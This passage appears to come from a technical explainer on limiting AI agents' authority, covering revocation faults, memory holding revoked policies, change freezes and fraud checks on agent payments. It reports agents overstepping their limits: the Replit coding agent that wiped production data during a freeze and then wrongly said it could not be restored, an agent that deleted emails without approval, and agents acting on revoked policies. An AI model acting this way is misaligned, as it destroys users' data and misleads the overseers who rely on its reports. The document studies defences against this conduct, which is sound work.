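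The paper's argument that an acknowledgement cannot prove enforcement compares two possible runs. In both, the issuer records the same revocation, and the receiver acknowledges and stores the same event. In the first run, every gateway then installs the refusal. In the second, the receiver's message to one gateway is lost, and that gateway lets a forbidden call through. The evidence up to C3 is identical in both runs, so any program that uses only this evidence must give the same verdict on both. It must either wrongly report the revocation as complete in the second run or never certify the first. To tell the runs apart, the program needs evidence from the gateways and from the systems where effects occur, or a stronger guarantee, such as gateways that refuse everything when they lose contact.

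The main experiment reproduced the second run on 16 cloud servers, eight of which were gateways. The rest ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), its database, two event receivers each responsible for four gateways, two target services, a program that sent the calls and another that caused the fault. One target service wrote files and the other wrote database rows. The researchers counted the calls' effects at these services instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

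Each block of the experiment replayed the same 225 calls under three conditions. Under normal delivery, both receivers passed the revocation on, and the gateways refused every call. In the fault condition, a firewall rule cut one receiver off from its four gateways but left everything else working. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the event, but its gateways admitted all 112 calls they received, and all 112 took effect. After the researchers removed the rule, the revocation reached the gateways, and they again refused every call.

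The team ran 30 blocks, then built a second set of 16 servers and ran 30 more. In every block the fault let through 112 of the 225 calls, or 49.78%. The researchers had assigned 112 calls to the four gateways behind the faulty receiver before the experiment began, so this figure reflects the layout and is not a failure rate. The experiment shows that an identity server can record a revocation as delivered while half the gateways go on accepting the agent, but it can't show how often that happens in real companies.

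A smaller test on one machine used a different policy engine and caused the fault in a different way, and again 112 calls took effect. This makes a defect in the team's own gateway code a less likely explanation.

### The test with a live agent

Replayed calls stay the same after a refusal, so Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose each action after seeing the result of the last. They used the unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for tasks that require software tools, with the language model gpt-4.1-mini. The agent attempted ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The researchers revoked the agent's access after its first tool call finished. They waited until both receivers had verified the event before showing the agent the result of that call and letting it choose its next action.

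| | Normal delivery | Fault after the receivers stored the event |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls the gateway allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

An agent soon gives up when its calls are refused but carries on with its task when they succeed, so the first row of calls is not evidence that the fault made the agent eleven times more active. The 145 effects came from 16 of the 20 runs, and two other runs made later calls that changed nothing. The agent also performed poorly, completing only four tasks to the benchmark's standard across all 60 runs, including those with no revocation. A more capable agent might have done more with its leftover access or finished sooner, and the test cannot show which.

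The researchers wrote the receivers, the gateways and the adapter that turned a Keycloak session event into a withdrawn delegation. They also designed the fault. Within those limits, the finding is convincing because the logic of the two runs predicts it, and the experiments need only show that the case can arise with real software.

### Repairing a missed revocation

Adding polling as a second delivery route does not automatically fix the problem. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, a receiver that polled Keycloak for events got the revocation and enforced it. But once a receiver acknowledges a pushed event, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer holds it for polling. A repair process therefore has to start when a gateway receipt is missing, or read from an independent record of revocations.

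The team also compared ten approaches in a simulation with 1,000 gateways, in which a fault hid the revocation from some gateways. With 20% of deliveries suppressed, only two kinds of approach met all the requirements for completeness, availability, evidence and overhead. Pushed events with an independent repair route allowed 0.877 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.549 for regular polling of a signed log. At 50% suppression, the repair route still allowed only 1.663 outdated calls per gateway, but the researchers report this as a failure because it needed 9.501 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 they had set beforehand.

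Querying the issuer on every request also failed in the simulation, partly because it took 600 messages per gateway. A company that queries the issuer only before payments and deletions would send far fewer, and that traffic would be easier to justify. Liu and colleagues mention three options for high-impact work: query the issuer directly, pause the agent's new calls until the receipts arrive, or end the affected parts of its task.

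They also built a monitor that collects the receipts and the records of effects and returns one of four verdicts: complete within the stated limits, partly enforced, indeterminate or violated. A late receipt does not cancel a violation. They tested the monitor on eight cases they had written themselves, only one of which was truly complete. A rule that relied on the receiver's stored event wrongly declared completion seven times, a rule that relied on gateway receipts did so five times, and the full monitor never did. Because the team wrote the cases to test the monitor, its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. The five errors still illustrate the limits of a receipt, which shows only that a gateway has installed a refusal, not whether a forbidden payment may have gone through before then.

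### Queued jobs, derived credentials and sub-agents

Even if every gateway refuses an agent, work it started earlier may continue elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a worker program that serves two separate grants of authority. Under one grant, an agent queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The company then successfully cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. The worker still takes the job from the queue and turns the reservation into a real effect, such as a purchase.

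Each step stopped less than the company intended. Cancelling a task is often only a request. Under MCP and A2A, protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents, a confirmed cancellation does not guarantee that the underlying work has stopped. Revoking a token stops the issuer from accepting it, but the agent may have already used it to obtain another credential or to start a job that never presents the token again. Ending a process does not show that sub-agents and scheduled tasks on other machines have stopped.

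Shutting down everything connected to grant A would also stop the worker's legitimate work under grant B. Zhu and Wang instead aim for what they call root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant of authority, and it is quiescent when nothing that depends on it can produce a new effect and the system has accounted for every effect that got through during the shutdown. Their protocol has five steps.

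1. The issuer retires the grant, so that nobody can obtain new credentials or delegations under it. They call this the root cut.
2. Every system where an effect could occur sets up a fence, a rule that refuses any later request relying on the retired grant.
3. Each system accounts for its unfinished work. It can close a job, record it as accepted before the fence, or move it to another valid grant after a fresh authorisation decision.
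4. The coordinator matches messages sent between systems with messages received. Without this step, two systems could both correctly report an empty queue while a job was travelling from one to the other.
5. A verifier examines the evidence and returns a verdict.

The verdict is Quiescent if the evidence is complete, Not-Quiescent if the verifier finds something still live, such as an open job or a message in transit, and Indeterminate if evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes a Not-Quiescent or Indeterminate verdict to Quiescent. If the bank in the supplier example offered no way to block or confirm a scheduled transfer, the verdict would remain Indeterminate, and someone would have to telephone the bank. A Quiescent verdict does not mean that anyone has reversed the earlier payments.

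Zhu and Wang, who both list the company Accentrust alongside a university, tested the protocol on 17 small cases. In two, software acknowledged a cancellation and then accepted the late effect. In another, the issuer retired the grant but no fence was in place, and the effect went through. With both the cut and the fence, the target refused the effect in two cases. It also refused after a restart and when a process with outdated information tried again. All 17 cases matched the expected outcomes. A separately written checker produced the same results and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately falsified.

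The tests ran locally and contacted no real provider. They support the claim that a fence at the target makes the difference, but they don't show that a company could get its bank, email service and cloud provider to install one. The protocol also needs a complete list of the systems involved, which few companies are likely to have. A more modest measure that would still close much of the gap is to attach the identifier of the delegation to each queued job and pass the job through the gateway when it runs. The policy engine can then recheck the delegation, so the job is only a proposal to act while it is in the queue.

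### What an agent remembers about its authority

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a preprint from the company AIFT, tests whether agents can rely on up-to-date memory systems to notice that their authority has ended. When a newer fact contradicts an older one, many such systems mark the older one as invalid and keep it for the record rather than deleting it. The preprint examines five of them: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee.

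In each scenario, the memory held an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. For example, the old policy might let one reviewer approve a software release. An agent then queried the memory with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The experiment tested nine language models on nine scenarios, with ten trials for each pairing.

Graphiti and mem0 both returned the revoked policy, even though it was clearly marked as revoked, and ranked it above its replacement. Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it after the researchers turned off a filter that it normally applies. The agents received the text of both policies but not the marks, and they took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). Filtering out revoked records before the agents saw them reduced that rate to zero. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts reduced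 it only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated.

The filter works only if the memory has marked the right record. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both the old and new policies but recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six. However, applications cannot filter on Zep's mark because Zep does not expose it to them.

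The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and results varied widely from one scenario to another. Agents allowed an export of personal data in 94% of trials when their instructions contained no safety rule. They made an over-limit transfer in only 4% of trials when their instructions prohibited it. The overall rate of 43% therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. The more general result is that none of the nine models was immune. Their rates ranged from 15% to 60%, and the most capable models had no clear advantage.

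A second agent that read the same memory did not provide an independent check. In a further test on Graphiti, a reviewing agent queried the memory with its own question, but still chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent had chosen it. Filtering both agents' reads removed the problem unless a decision based on the old policy had been written back into memory. When the researchers stored such a decision as a new record, later agents acted unsafely in 72% of runs even with the filter on, because the new record carried no mark. The rate was 7.5% when Graphiti's normal process selected which records to keep, because it discarded most of these records.

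These experiments concern remembered policies, not access tokens, but an agent that reports "the manager has authorised me to pay suppliers" is drawing on the same kind of memory. The gateway should therefore check this statement. The agent can supply the delegation's identifier so that the policy engine can find the record, but the engine must read the status directly from the system where the manager would have withdrawn the delegation.

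## Checking for open incidents and change freezes

An agent can have valid authority at a time when it shouldn't act. If the payment company's ledger starts recording some transfers twice, the payment agent's token doesn't need to be revoked, but its payments should stop until someone repairs the ledger. The policy engine can detect this only from an incident record, which must be specific enough to match against a proposed action. If the fault begins at 14:00 and an engineer declares an incident at 14:12, the engine has no record to check for the first 12 minutes.

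| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Affected service | Payments ledger | Find the actions that depend on the ledger |
| Severity | 2, where 1 is the worst | Choose between holding an action and asking for approval |
| Start of the fault | 14:00, estimated | Find payments already sent that someone should review |
| Declared by, and when | On-call payments engineer, 14:12 | Confirm that this person may declare a ledger incident |
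| Held actions | Supplier payments and refunds | Defer requests of these kinds |

An incident is an unplanned fault or attack, and nobody knows in advance when it will end. A change freeze is a set period, such as the days around a sales peak, when an organization chooses not to alter production systems, often while everything is working. It normally pauses software releases and database changes but not supplier payments. A degraded dependency is a service the action relies on that has become slow or unreliable, whether or not anyone has declared an incident. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* counts the health of such services, including monitoring tools, among the facts that can affect an agent's authority. If the ledger's monitoring has failed, an absence of alarms is no longer evidence that the ledger works.

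The engine can lift a freeze at its scheduled end, and it can lift a hold for a degraded dependency once the measurements return to normal. An incident should stay open until a person closes it.

### The Replit case

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted live business data during a freeze. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to production systems. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Most other details come from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's output.

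The freeze was a written rule against unapproved changes in `replit.md`, a file of instructions for the agent, according to heise's German news report *Artificial intelligence*. The agent could reach the production database because Replit then used one database for previews, tests and live data. By its own account, the agent ran a command that pushes changes to the database after the database appeared empty. SaaStr says that its team repeated the instruction eleven times in capitals, and that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

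Even a perfect revocation check would not have stopped the command, because nobody had withdrawn the Replit agent's access. Okta, an identity-security company that sells controls for agents, describes the agent as fully credentialed and says there was no breach.

Lemkin's experience suggests that an instruction alone does not enforce a freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried again to impose a freeze on 20 July and that, by his account, the agent broke it within seconds. An agent can also lose an instruction from its working text. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a user's emails without approval. The user said this happened because the agent had summarised its conversation history and lost her instruction to wait.

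Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the Replit case offline. They asked agents to fix a bug in a project under a code freeze, using one version whose tests ran on the production database and another whose tests ran on a temporary one. Current models wiped production rows in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 sessions with the second. Across the study's replications of reported incidents, restating the relevant rule did not prevent most of the harm. A warning that named the specific hazard worked much better, but someone has to know about the hazard to write it. The study is a preprint, and language models built and reviewed the replications.

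The experiment only partly supports Lemkin's conclusion. Both copies were under the freeze, so the comparison shows the effect of sharing a database, not how much an enforced freeze would have helped. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data even without a freeze, and one of the changes Replit made was to separate them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of how insurers might reconstruct such losses, also treats the agent's access to production data as the decisive issue.

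An agent can also break a freeze through a command that looks harmless. Running the tests is an ordinary step in fixing a bug, so a gateway that examined only the command would have no basis for treating it as a risk to data. An enforced freeze therefore has to apply where the data changes, for instance in a connector that holds the only credentials that can write to the production database. A freeze that covered only software releases would not have blocked the Replit agent's database command.

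### Change calendars, deployment gates and error budgets

Operations teams already use tools that hold this kind of status in a form a policy engine can read. AWS's *GetCalendarState*, documentation from Amazon's cloud division, describes a query to a change calendar that returns either OPEN or CLOSED. AWS's *Getting the state of a change calendar* gives a sample reply:

`{ "State": "OPEN", "AtTime": "2020-07-30T16:18:18Z", "NextTransitionTime": "2020-07-31T00:00:00Z" }`

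The calendar allows changes at 16:18 and is due to close at midnight. The engine should still query it before each change, because someone may add an emergency freeze before then. If a query names several calendars, the reply is OPEN only if all of them are open, so one team's open calendar cannot override another team's freeze. A company can also set a calendar to closed by default and enter the periods when changes are allowed. This suits rare and dangerous changes, because a forgotten entry then blocks a change instead of permitting it.

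A change-freeze calendar prevents changes only if some component checks it and enforces the freeze. Google Cloud's *Restrict deploy behavior using policies* describes a service that does both for software releases.

1. A person or program requests a release.
2. The service checks whether the requester has permission.
3. It looks for a freeze that covers this release pipeline and target at the time of the request.
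4. If it finds one, it blocks the release, even though the requester has permission.

The Replit agent never encountered the last step. A freeze in this service can also block only some actions, such as creating a release, while still allowing rollbacks. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* shows that a freeze can distinguish user requests from those made by the service's own automation. An agent that issues commands through the ordinary interface would probably count as a user, so a freeze that covered only automation would not stop it.

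Deployment gates tied to alarms can block a release when an unexpected fault occurs. The gate in Microsoft's *AzureMonitor@1* checks for active alerts, which a team can filter by resource and five severity levels, and passes if none is active "at the time of sampling". Microsoft's *Control Deployments using Release Gates* describes a gate that counts matching work items, so a company that records incidents as work items could block releases while any remain open.

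AWS (2024) offers a condition that rolls back a release if an alarm goes off in the following 60 minutes. A settled payment can't be rolled back this way, so it needs to be checked beforehand. The alarm rule in AWS's *CloudWatchAlarm* has a state for insufficient data as well as OK and ALARM, and an engine should not treat missing data as OK.

Release limits tied to error budgets respond to a service's recent record. An error budget is the amount of failure that a team has agreed to tolerate. In Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, a service that aims for 99.9% success and receives a million requests in four weeks has this budget:

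(1 − 0.999) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 errors

Under the sample policy, if the service exceeds its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults, because changes account for roughly 70% of outages. An exceeded budget is therefore a reason to refuse a coding agent's new release, but it has little bearing on whether a supplier payment should go out.

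### Which actions an incident should hold

An incident on the payments ledger should hold payments but not calendar bookings. For the engine to tell them apart, the company must list the services that each action depends on. If *D*(*a*) is the set of services that action *a* needs, and *I* is the set of services with an open incident serious enough to hold actions, the rule is

hold *a* if *D*(*a*) ∩ *I* ≠ ∅

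which means that the engine holds the action if at least one service is in both sets. A plain booking needs only the calendar service, so it goes ahead. A booking that takes a deposit also needs the ledger, so it waits. The list must include indirect dependencies too. If the ledger runs on a shared database and an engineer declares the incident on the database, payments would otherwise continue.

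The stop switch already exists to hold every action. Doing the same here would be simpler, but it would hold bookings needlessly, and people would then ask for exemptions that might also cover payments.

### Letting a repair agent act

Splunk, which sells monitoring software, warns in its guide *Using Azure DevOps integrations for events and alerting* that a deployment gate tied to a service's own alerts may prevent engineers from releasing the fix during an incident. It recommends tying gates to the upstream services that the team's software relies on. It also notes that people can dismiss the gates in Microsoft's pipelines with a single click. This is convenient for an engineer under pressure, but an agent with the same access could also dismiss them.

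Google Cloud requires a separate permission to override a freeze, and its documentation gives the example of rolling back a bad release. Google Cloud also offers a role for people who only need to override freezes. The policy administrator's role can override a freeze too, but it can also edit or delete one, so a repair agent should not have that role. Anyone with the override permission can use it alone, so a company that wants a second approver must add that step.

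For the ledger incident, the exception might be recorded as follows:

- Agent: the ledger repair agent, and no other.
- Actions: restart the ledger service and roll back this morning's release.
- Reason: the incident's reference number.
- Expiry: 15:15, or when the incident closes if that is sooner.
- Approval: the on-call engineer requests the exception, and a second engineer approves it.

Like lifting a supplier hold, the exception gives the agent no new authority, so an agent without permission to roll back releases still needs someone to delegate that permission. The agent must also be unable to close the incident or extend its own exception.

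Errico prohibits any mode that bypasses policy evaluation, so the exception should be a rule that the policy engine applies, and the revocation check should still run. Bhadane and colleagues allow "break-glass" access (privileged access for emergencies) but require the system to log it.

Business deadlines create pressure for a different kind of exception. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, describe a "silver bullet" that lets product managers release a critical feature during a freeze. They advise making it rare and difficult to use, and treating each use as a failure that requires a written review. Teams should review repairs too, but engineers who expect blame for using an exception may hesitate to repair the ledger when it is down.

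Lifting a hold has its own risks. Hilton and his co-authors, all at Google, expect an unusual number of failures in the week after a holiday freeze, when the accumulated changes reach users together. A payment agent that sends 30 payments a minute would have 1,800 payments waiting after a one-hour hold. The gateway should release them gradually and check each one again, because a supplier may have gone on hold in the meantime.

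### Faults that nobody has declared yet

An incident check can find only what someone has recorded. In the ledger example, the fault began at 14:00 and the engineer declared it at 14:12. With illustrative figures, the number of payments that the agent sent in between is

30 payments per minute × 12 minutes = 360 payments

The engine checked incident status before each of the 360 payments and correctly found no open incident, because the incident record did not exist until 14:12. Checking more often would have made no difference. The payments were in effect unchecked for the fault itself. Many may be harmless, but someone has to review them all, so the record needs the estimated start of the fault as well as the time the incident was declared.

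An automatic health signal, such as a rise in the ledger's error rate, can shorten the gap. If it held payments after two minutes, only 60 would go out, 300 fewer than before. But suppose the signal also raises four false alarms for every real incident, and each false alarm holds payments for ten minutes. That delays 1,200 sound payments:

4 × 10 × 30 = 1,200

If all 300 intercepted payments would have gone wrong, the signal is worth using when a wrong payment costs more than four times as much as a delayed one. If only one in ten would have gone wrong, that threshold rises to forty times. A duplicate $12,000 transfer could easily cost forty times as much as a ten-minute delay, but for small refunds the signal may cost more than it saves.

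The company can limit the disruption from false alarms by letting a signal defer payments for only a few minutes while an engineer investigates. The engineer then declares an incident or releases the payments. If nobody responds in time, the payments should go to a person for approval rather than being sent automatically. Repeated false alarms also make engineers less careful when they investigate the next one.

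Signals can also miss faults. Thurgood's policy accounts for the possibility that monitoring miscategorizes errors, which can use up an error budget when no user was affected or hide a failure that should have used it up. A ledger that responds quickly but credits the wrong supplier would not trigger alarms based on speed or error rate, and the first warning might be a call from an unpaid supplier.

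## Checking account state and fraud risk

An incident on the payments ledger can put every payment on hold, but a freeze on one account should hold only the payments that involve that account. The policy engine can apply a simple rule to account state because it is a recorded fact. Fraud risk is an estimate, so the company must decide how high it has to be before the engine holds or blocks a payment.

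### Which account to read

The table lists common account states and one reasonable response to each when an agent tries to pay a supplier $12,000.

| State | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The account works normally | Continue with the other checks |
| Frozen | A bank or the company has temporarily stopped its use | Deny if it is the payer's account, defer if it is the payee's |
| Closed | Nobody can use the account again | Deny, and ask the supplier for new details |
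| Disputed | The company contests an invoice or a charge | Defer that invoice but pay the others |
| Legal hold | A court case or investigation requires the company to preserve something | Deny if the hold covers the money; if it covers only records, allow the payment but block deletion of the records |
| Over limit | The payment would exceed a balance or spending limit | Deny, or step up to someone who can raise the limit |
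| Recently changed | The account has a new owner or new bank details | Step up until someone confirms the change |

An account can be in several of these states at once, so a register with a single status field may show "active" for an account that is also in dispute. The step-up after a recent change to bank details should end when someone confirms the details with the supplier, because a thief who made the change could wait out a fixed period such as 30 days.

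A payment involves at least three accounts: the payer's, the payee's and that of the user behind the agent. In the supplier example, these are the company's bank account, the supplier's account and the manager's staff account, which someone may have taken over (a RISC event could signal this). In a refund, the customer is the payee. Checking only the payer's account would miss most of the states in the table.

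These facts are rarely all in one place. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a benchmark for detecting fraud in agents' payments, Srivastava and Paul (2026) separate evidence about the agent, the payment request, the payment network, the other party, and the person or organisation that the agent represents. They conclude that no single party observes all five. For example, the company knows about its own hold on the supplier, but only the supplier's bank knows for certain whether the supplier's account is still open.

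### Reserving balances and limits

Suppose the company's account holds $20,000 and two agents each try to pay a supplier $12,000. The engine reads the balance for both within the same second, finds enough money each time, and approves both payments, which total $24,000. Both readings are correct and up to date. Reading the balance more often would make this rarer but would not prevent it.

The ledger can prevent it by reserving the money in the same step as it checks the balance. If *B* is the balance, *R* is the amount already reserved and *a* is the new payment, the ledger accepts the payment only if

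*a* ≤ *B* − *R*

and adds *a* to *R* before it answers any other request. The first agent reserves $12,000, which leaves $8,000 available, so the ledger refuses the second. When a payment settles, the ledger subtracts it from both *B* and *R*. When a payment definitely fails, the ledger subtracts it from *R* alone. If nobody knows whether the payment went through, the reservation should stay, because another agent could otherwise spend money that has already gone.

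Budgets, daily refund totals and limits on quantity need the same treatment. Zhou and Zhang's two purchasing agents bought two items when the user wanted one; each would have needed to reserve the single purchase first. But an agent that abandons its task leaves the reserved money unavailable. Letting reservations expire releases the money, provided the gateway refuses to send a payment whose reservation has expired.

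Reservation is harder when several companies share the work. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, a user signs a mandate that states what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a mandate to include a total budget and a limit on repeat use, but applying these limits requires someone to track the mandate's earlier uses. The protocol also forbids an agent from presenting another such mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. That rule depends on the agent's compliance, although the same documentation treats an agent as a potential attacker. The party that releases the payment credential should therefore keep its own record of the mandate's use.

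A reservation doesn't stop the limit from changing. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue while new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. The order carries version number 41 and the current version is 42, so the gateway rejects the order and requires a new authorisation.

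### Accounts and credentials that the agent obtains

An agent may also open its own accounts. To track a delivery, it might register with a shipping service and receive a credential that also lets it order shipments. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that approving a purchase does not settle whether the agent may use what it receives. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only server. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

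Their design keeps a new resource inactive until the system has confirmed what it can do.

1. The agent proposes the acquisition.
2. The system reserves the money or whatever else the acquisition will use up.
3. The system sends the order.
4. A broker, which sits between the agent and the provider, stores the result where the agent cannot use it.
5. The broker reads the provider's records to establish the resource's actual powers.
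6. The system makes a new authorisation decision about those powers. If they are acceptable, the agent receives a reference to the credential, and the broker keeps the credential itself.

If the provider's records leave a power unclear, the system must assume the widest power consistent with the evidence or refuse to activate the resource. It also considers combinations of powers, because an agent might be allowed to hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing externally, but not both. Free resources count too, because an agent limited to one helper could otherwise use four aliases to sign up for four free ones.

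Refunding a purchase does not cancel the credential. The company must still close the account and revoke the credential, then check that both have happened.

Zhu and Wang, of Accentrust, report that their rules accepted all 20 harmless test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with software containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorised request to start a container. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, so these results mainly confirm that the rules do what they were written to do. They also audited material from five sources, divided into 32 units, and found that no single unit supplied all the information that activation requires. A company using the design may therefore have to combine several provider records or leave the account inactive.

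### When blocking is cheaper than allowing

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and *C* the cost of wrongly blocking an honest one. Allowing the payment has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

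The amounts and rates in this calculation, and in those that follow for step-up and flags, are illustrative. If a wrong block costs $40 and the company would lose the whole payment to fraud, the thresholds are

- for a $12,000 payment, 40 / 12,040, or about 0.33%
- for a $100 payment, 40 / 140, or about 29%

So a 5% chance of fraud is more than enough reason to block the large payment, but not the small one. A single threshold for all payments would either let large frauds through or block many small, legitimate payments.

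The formula needs accurate inputs. *L* is smaller than the payment if the bank can recover some of the money. *C* should include the harm to the person whose payment fails, which can change the threshold considerably. If wrongly blocking a $1,000 rent payment costs the tenant $400, the threshold is about 29%, but if it costs $40, the threshold is about 4%. *p* must be a probability, and a fraud score of 70 out of 100 can't be treated as a 70% chance of fraud unless someone has checked the score against past payments.

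### Step-up for the middle range

Allowing and blocking are not the only choices. Suppose that a telephone call to the supplier costs *S*, detects a share *d* of frauds, and lets every honest payment proceed. Its expected cost is *S* + (1 − *d*)*pL*. The call is cheaper than allowing the payment when

*p* > *S* / (*dL*)

and blocking becomes cheaper than the call when

*p* > (*C* − *S*) / (*C* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

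If the call costs $5 and detects 90% of frauds, the company should respond as follows.

| Payment | Allow | Step up | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | Below 0.05% | 0.05% to 2.8% | Above 2.8% |
| $100 | Below 5.6% | 5.6% to 70% | Above 70% |

A call is a weaker check if finance staff use the telephone number in the changed supplier record, because they might be calling the thief. If the call detected only half of frauds, blocking the $12,000 payment would cost less than calling once the probability of fraud reached about 0.6%.

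For very small payments, human review is too expensive at any level of risk. Srivastava and Paul found a median payment of $0.007 in the production data behind their benchmark, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much as the payment. At that assumed price, running their detectors on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for review, to protect $18 of payments. They conclude that a person should review an agent, rather than each payment, once enough evidence has built up against the agent. The cost problem largely disappears for payments of a few dollars or more.

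An agent must not be able to complete the extra checks ("step-ups") meant for its user. In AP2, the user approves a purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on deterministic code, not a language model. Any party to the payment can require another check there, such as 3-D Secure, in which a bank asks the cardholder to confirm a card payment. A merchant can also bring the user back to approve the exact purchase.

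### What a flag means when fraud is rare

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent. A detector catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, so the number of flags is

(0.80 × 100) + (0.01 × 99,900) = 80 + 999 = 1,079

Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged payments (7.4%) are fraudulent. The detector is decent, but honest payments are so much more common than fraudulent ones that mistakenly flagging a small share of them produces most of the flags.

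If the flagged payments are $12,000 each, a 7.4% chance of fraud is well above the point where blocking costs least. If they are $100 each, blocking them all would prevent $8,000 in losses but cost $39,960 in wrong blocks. Step-up, which here means calling about each payment, would prevent $7,200 in losses and cost $5,395, so it is just worthwhile.

Adding detectors can increase the total number of false alarms, because each detector produces its own. Srivastava and Paul report that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of harmless traffic, would together send 47% of it for review. To avoid this, they set one threshold on the detectors' combined score.

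### Fraud signals when the buyer is an agent

Fraud detectors built for human shoppers look for signs that the usual customer is at the usual device, such as a familiar phone, a normal location, a plausible typing speed and a typical time of day. An agent may run in a data centre alongside thousands of others, fill in a form instantly and buy at 3 a.m. because the price has just dropped. Such a detector may therefore flag a legitimate agent as a criminal's script. It is also much less able to detect when a criminal has taken over the agent.

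Payment companies propose to replace some of these signals with proof of the agent's identity and of the user's permission. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how approved agents sign their requests so that merchants can tell them apart from malicious bots. Merchants or their infrastructure providers check each signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The initial specifications apply only to Visa's network. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, which covers agents that transact with Visa and with Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, shows a sample request whose signature expires after an hour. The request also contains a one-time value so that nobody can copy and reuse it.

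AP2 concentrates on what the user permitted. A mandate can contain risk signals that the trusted surface collected when the user signed it, but the field is optional. If a user signs a mandate on Monday to buy shoes once they cost less than $100, and the agent buys them on Friday, the signals are four days old. Someone may have taken over the user's account by then, so the bank still needs to assess the payment on Friday.

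The Agentic Commerce Protocol limits the damage that a stolen payment credential can do. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which is part of the protocol, the merchant receives a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry time, tied to that merchant and one checkout. Every request for a token must also include a risk signal, according to the protocol's *Delegate payment* reference page.

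These documents explain mechanisms but do not measure their effect on fraud. PayPal, for example, only describes how its fraud engines could use information from mandates. AP2's *Privacy and Security*, which predates the current version, calls the agent's identity a new and critical signal for fraud analysis. Identity could plausibly help detect impostors, but a valid signature does not show whether someone has taken control of the agent. According to *Agentic commerce*, a page from the payment company Checkout.com, merchants remain responsible for fraud and disputed charges, so they have a financial reason to keep their own checks.

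### Results from simulated payments

Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, tested a system that approves, reviews or rejects agents' payments. Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, used synthetic card transactions to which he added simulated agents, spending limits and five kinds of attack.

The system rejected every payment outside an agent's permitted scope and every misuse of a delegation. It approved about 0.4% of payments by impostors but 27% of those by compromised agents, which still had valid credentials. Scope violations and delegation misuse were relatively easy to catch, because a rule can compare a payment directly with the limits that the simulation assigned. The result for compromised agents is a better guide to how hard fraud detection is.

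Overall, the system approved 35% of fraudulent payments and held or rejected about 1% of legitimate ones. The frauds it approved made up only 17% of the total value of fraud, so it mostly missed smaller ones. Information about customers' past behaviour improved detection much more than information about the agents did. But the transactions imitate those of human cardholders, and one useful signal, activity at night, may be much weaker for agents that shop at any hour.

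Srivastava and Paul studied fraud that identity checks cannot detect, in which a genuine seller takes too much money. Both work at Gordon AI, which develops the detectors they tested. Their synthetic benchmark contains 20 kinds of fraud, six of them involving genuine sellers. The researchers set the detectors to flag up to 10% of harmless sessions. In the test, the detectors flagged 6.5% of those sessions and detected eight kinds of fraud no better than chance. They caught only 3% of cases in which a seller overcharged by 15% to 70%, because 14.6% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quoted price.

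Srivastava and Paul expect overcharging to be easier to detect with protocols that fix a quote at checkout, because a detector could compare the quote with the final charge. They have no traffic from such protocols to test this. They also tested only about 30 cases of each kind of fraud, so the detection rate for each kind has a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points.

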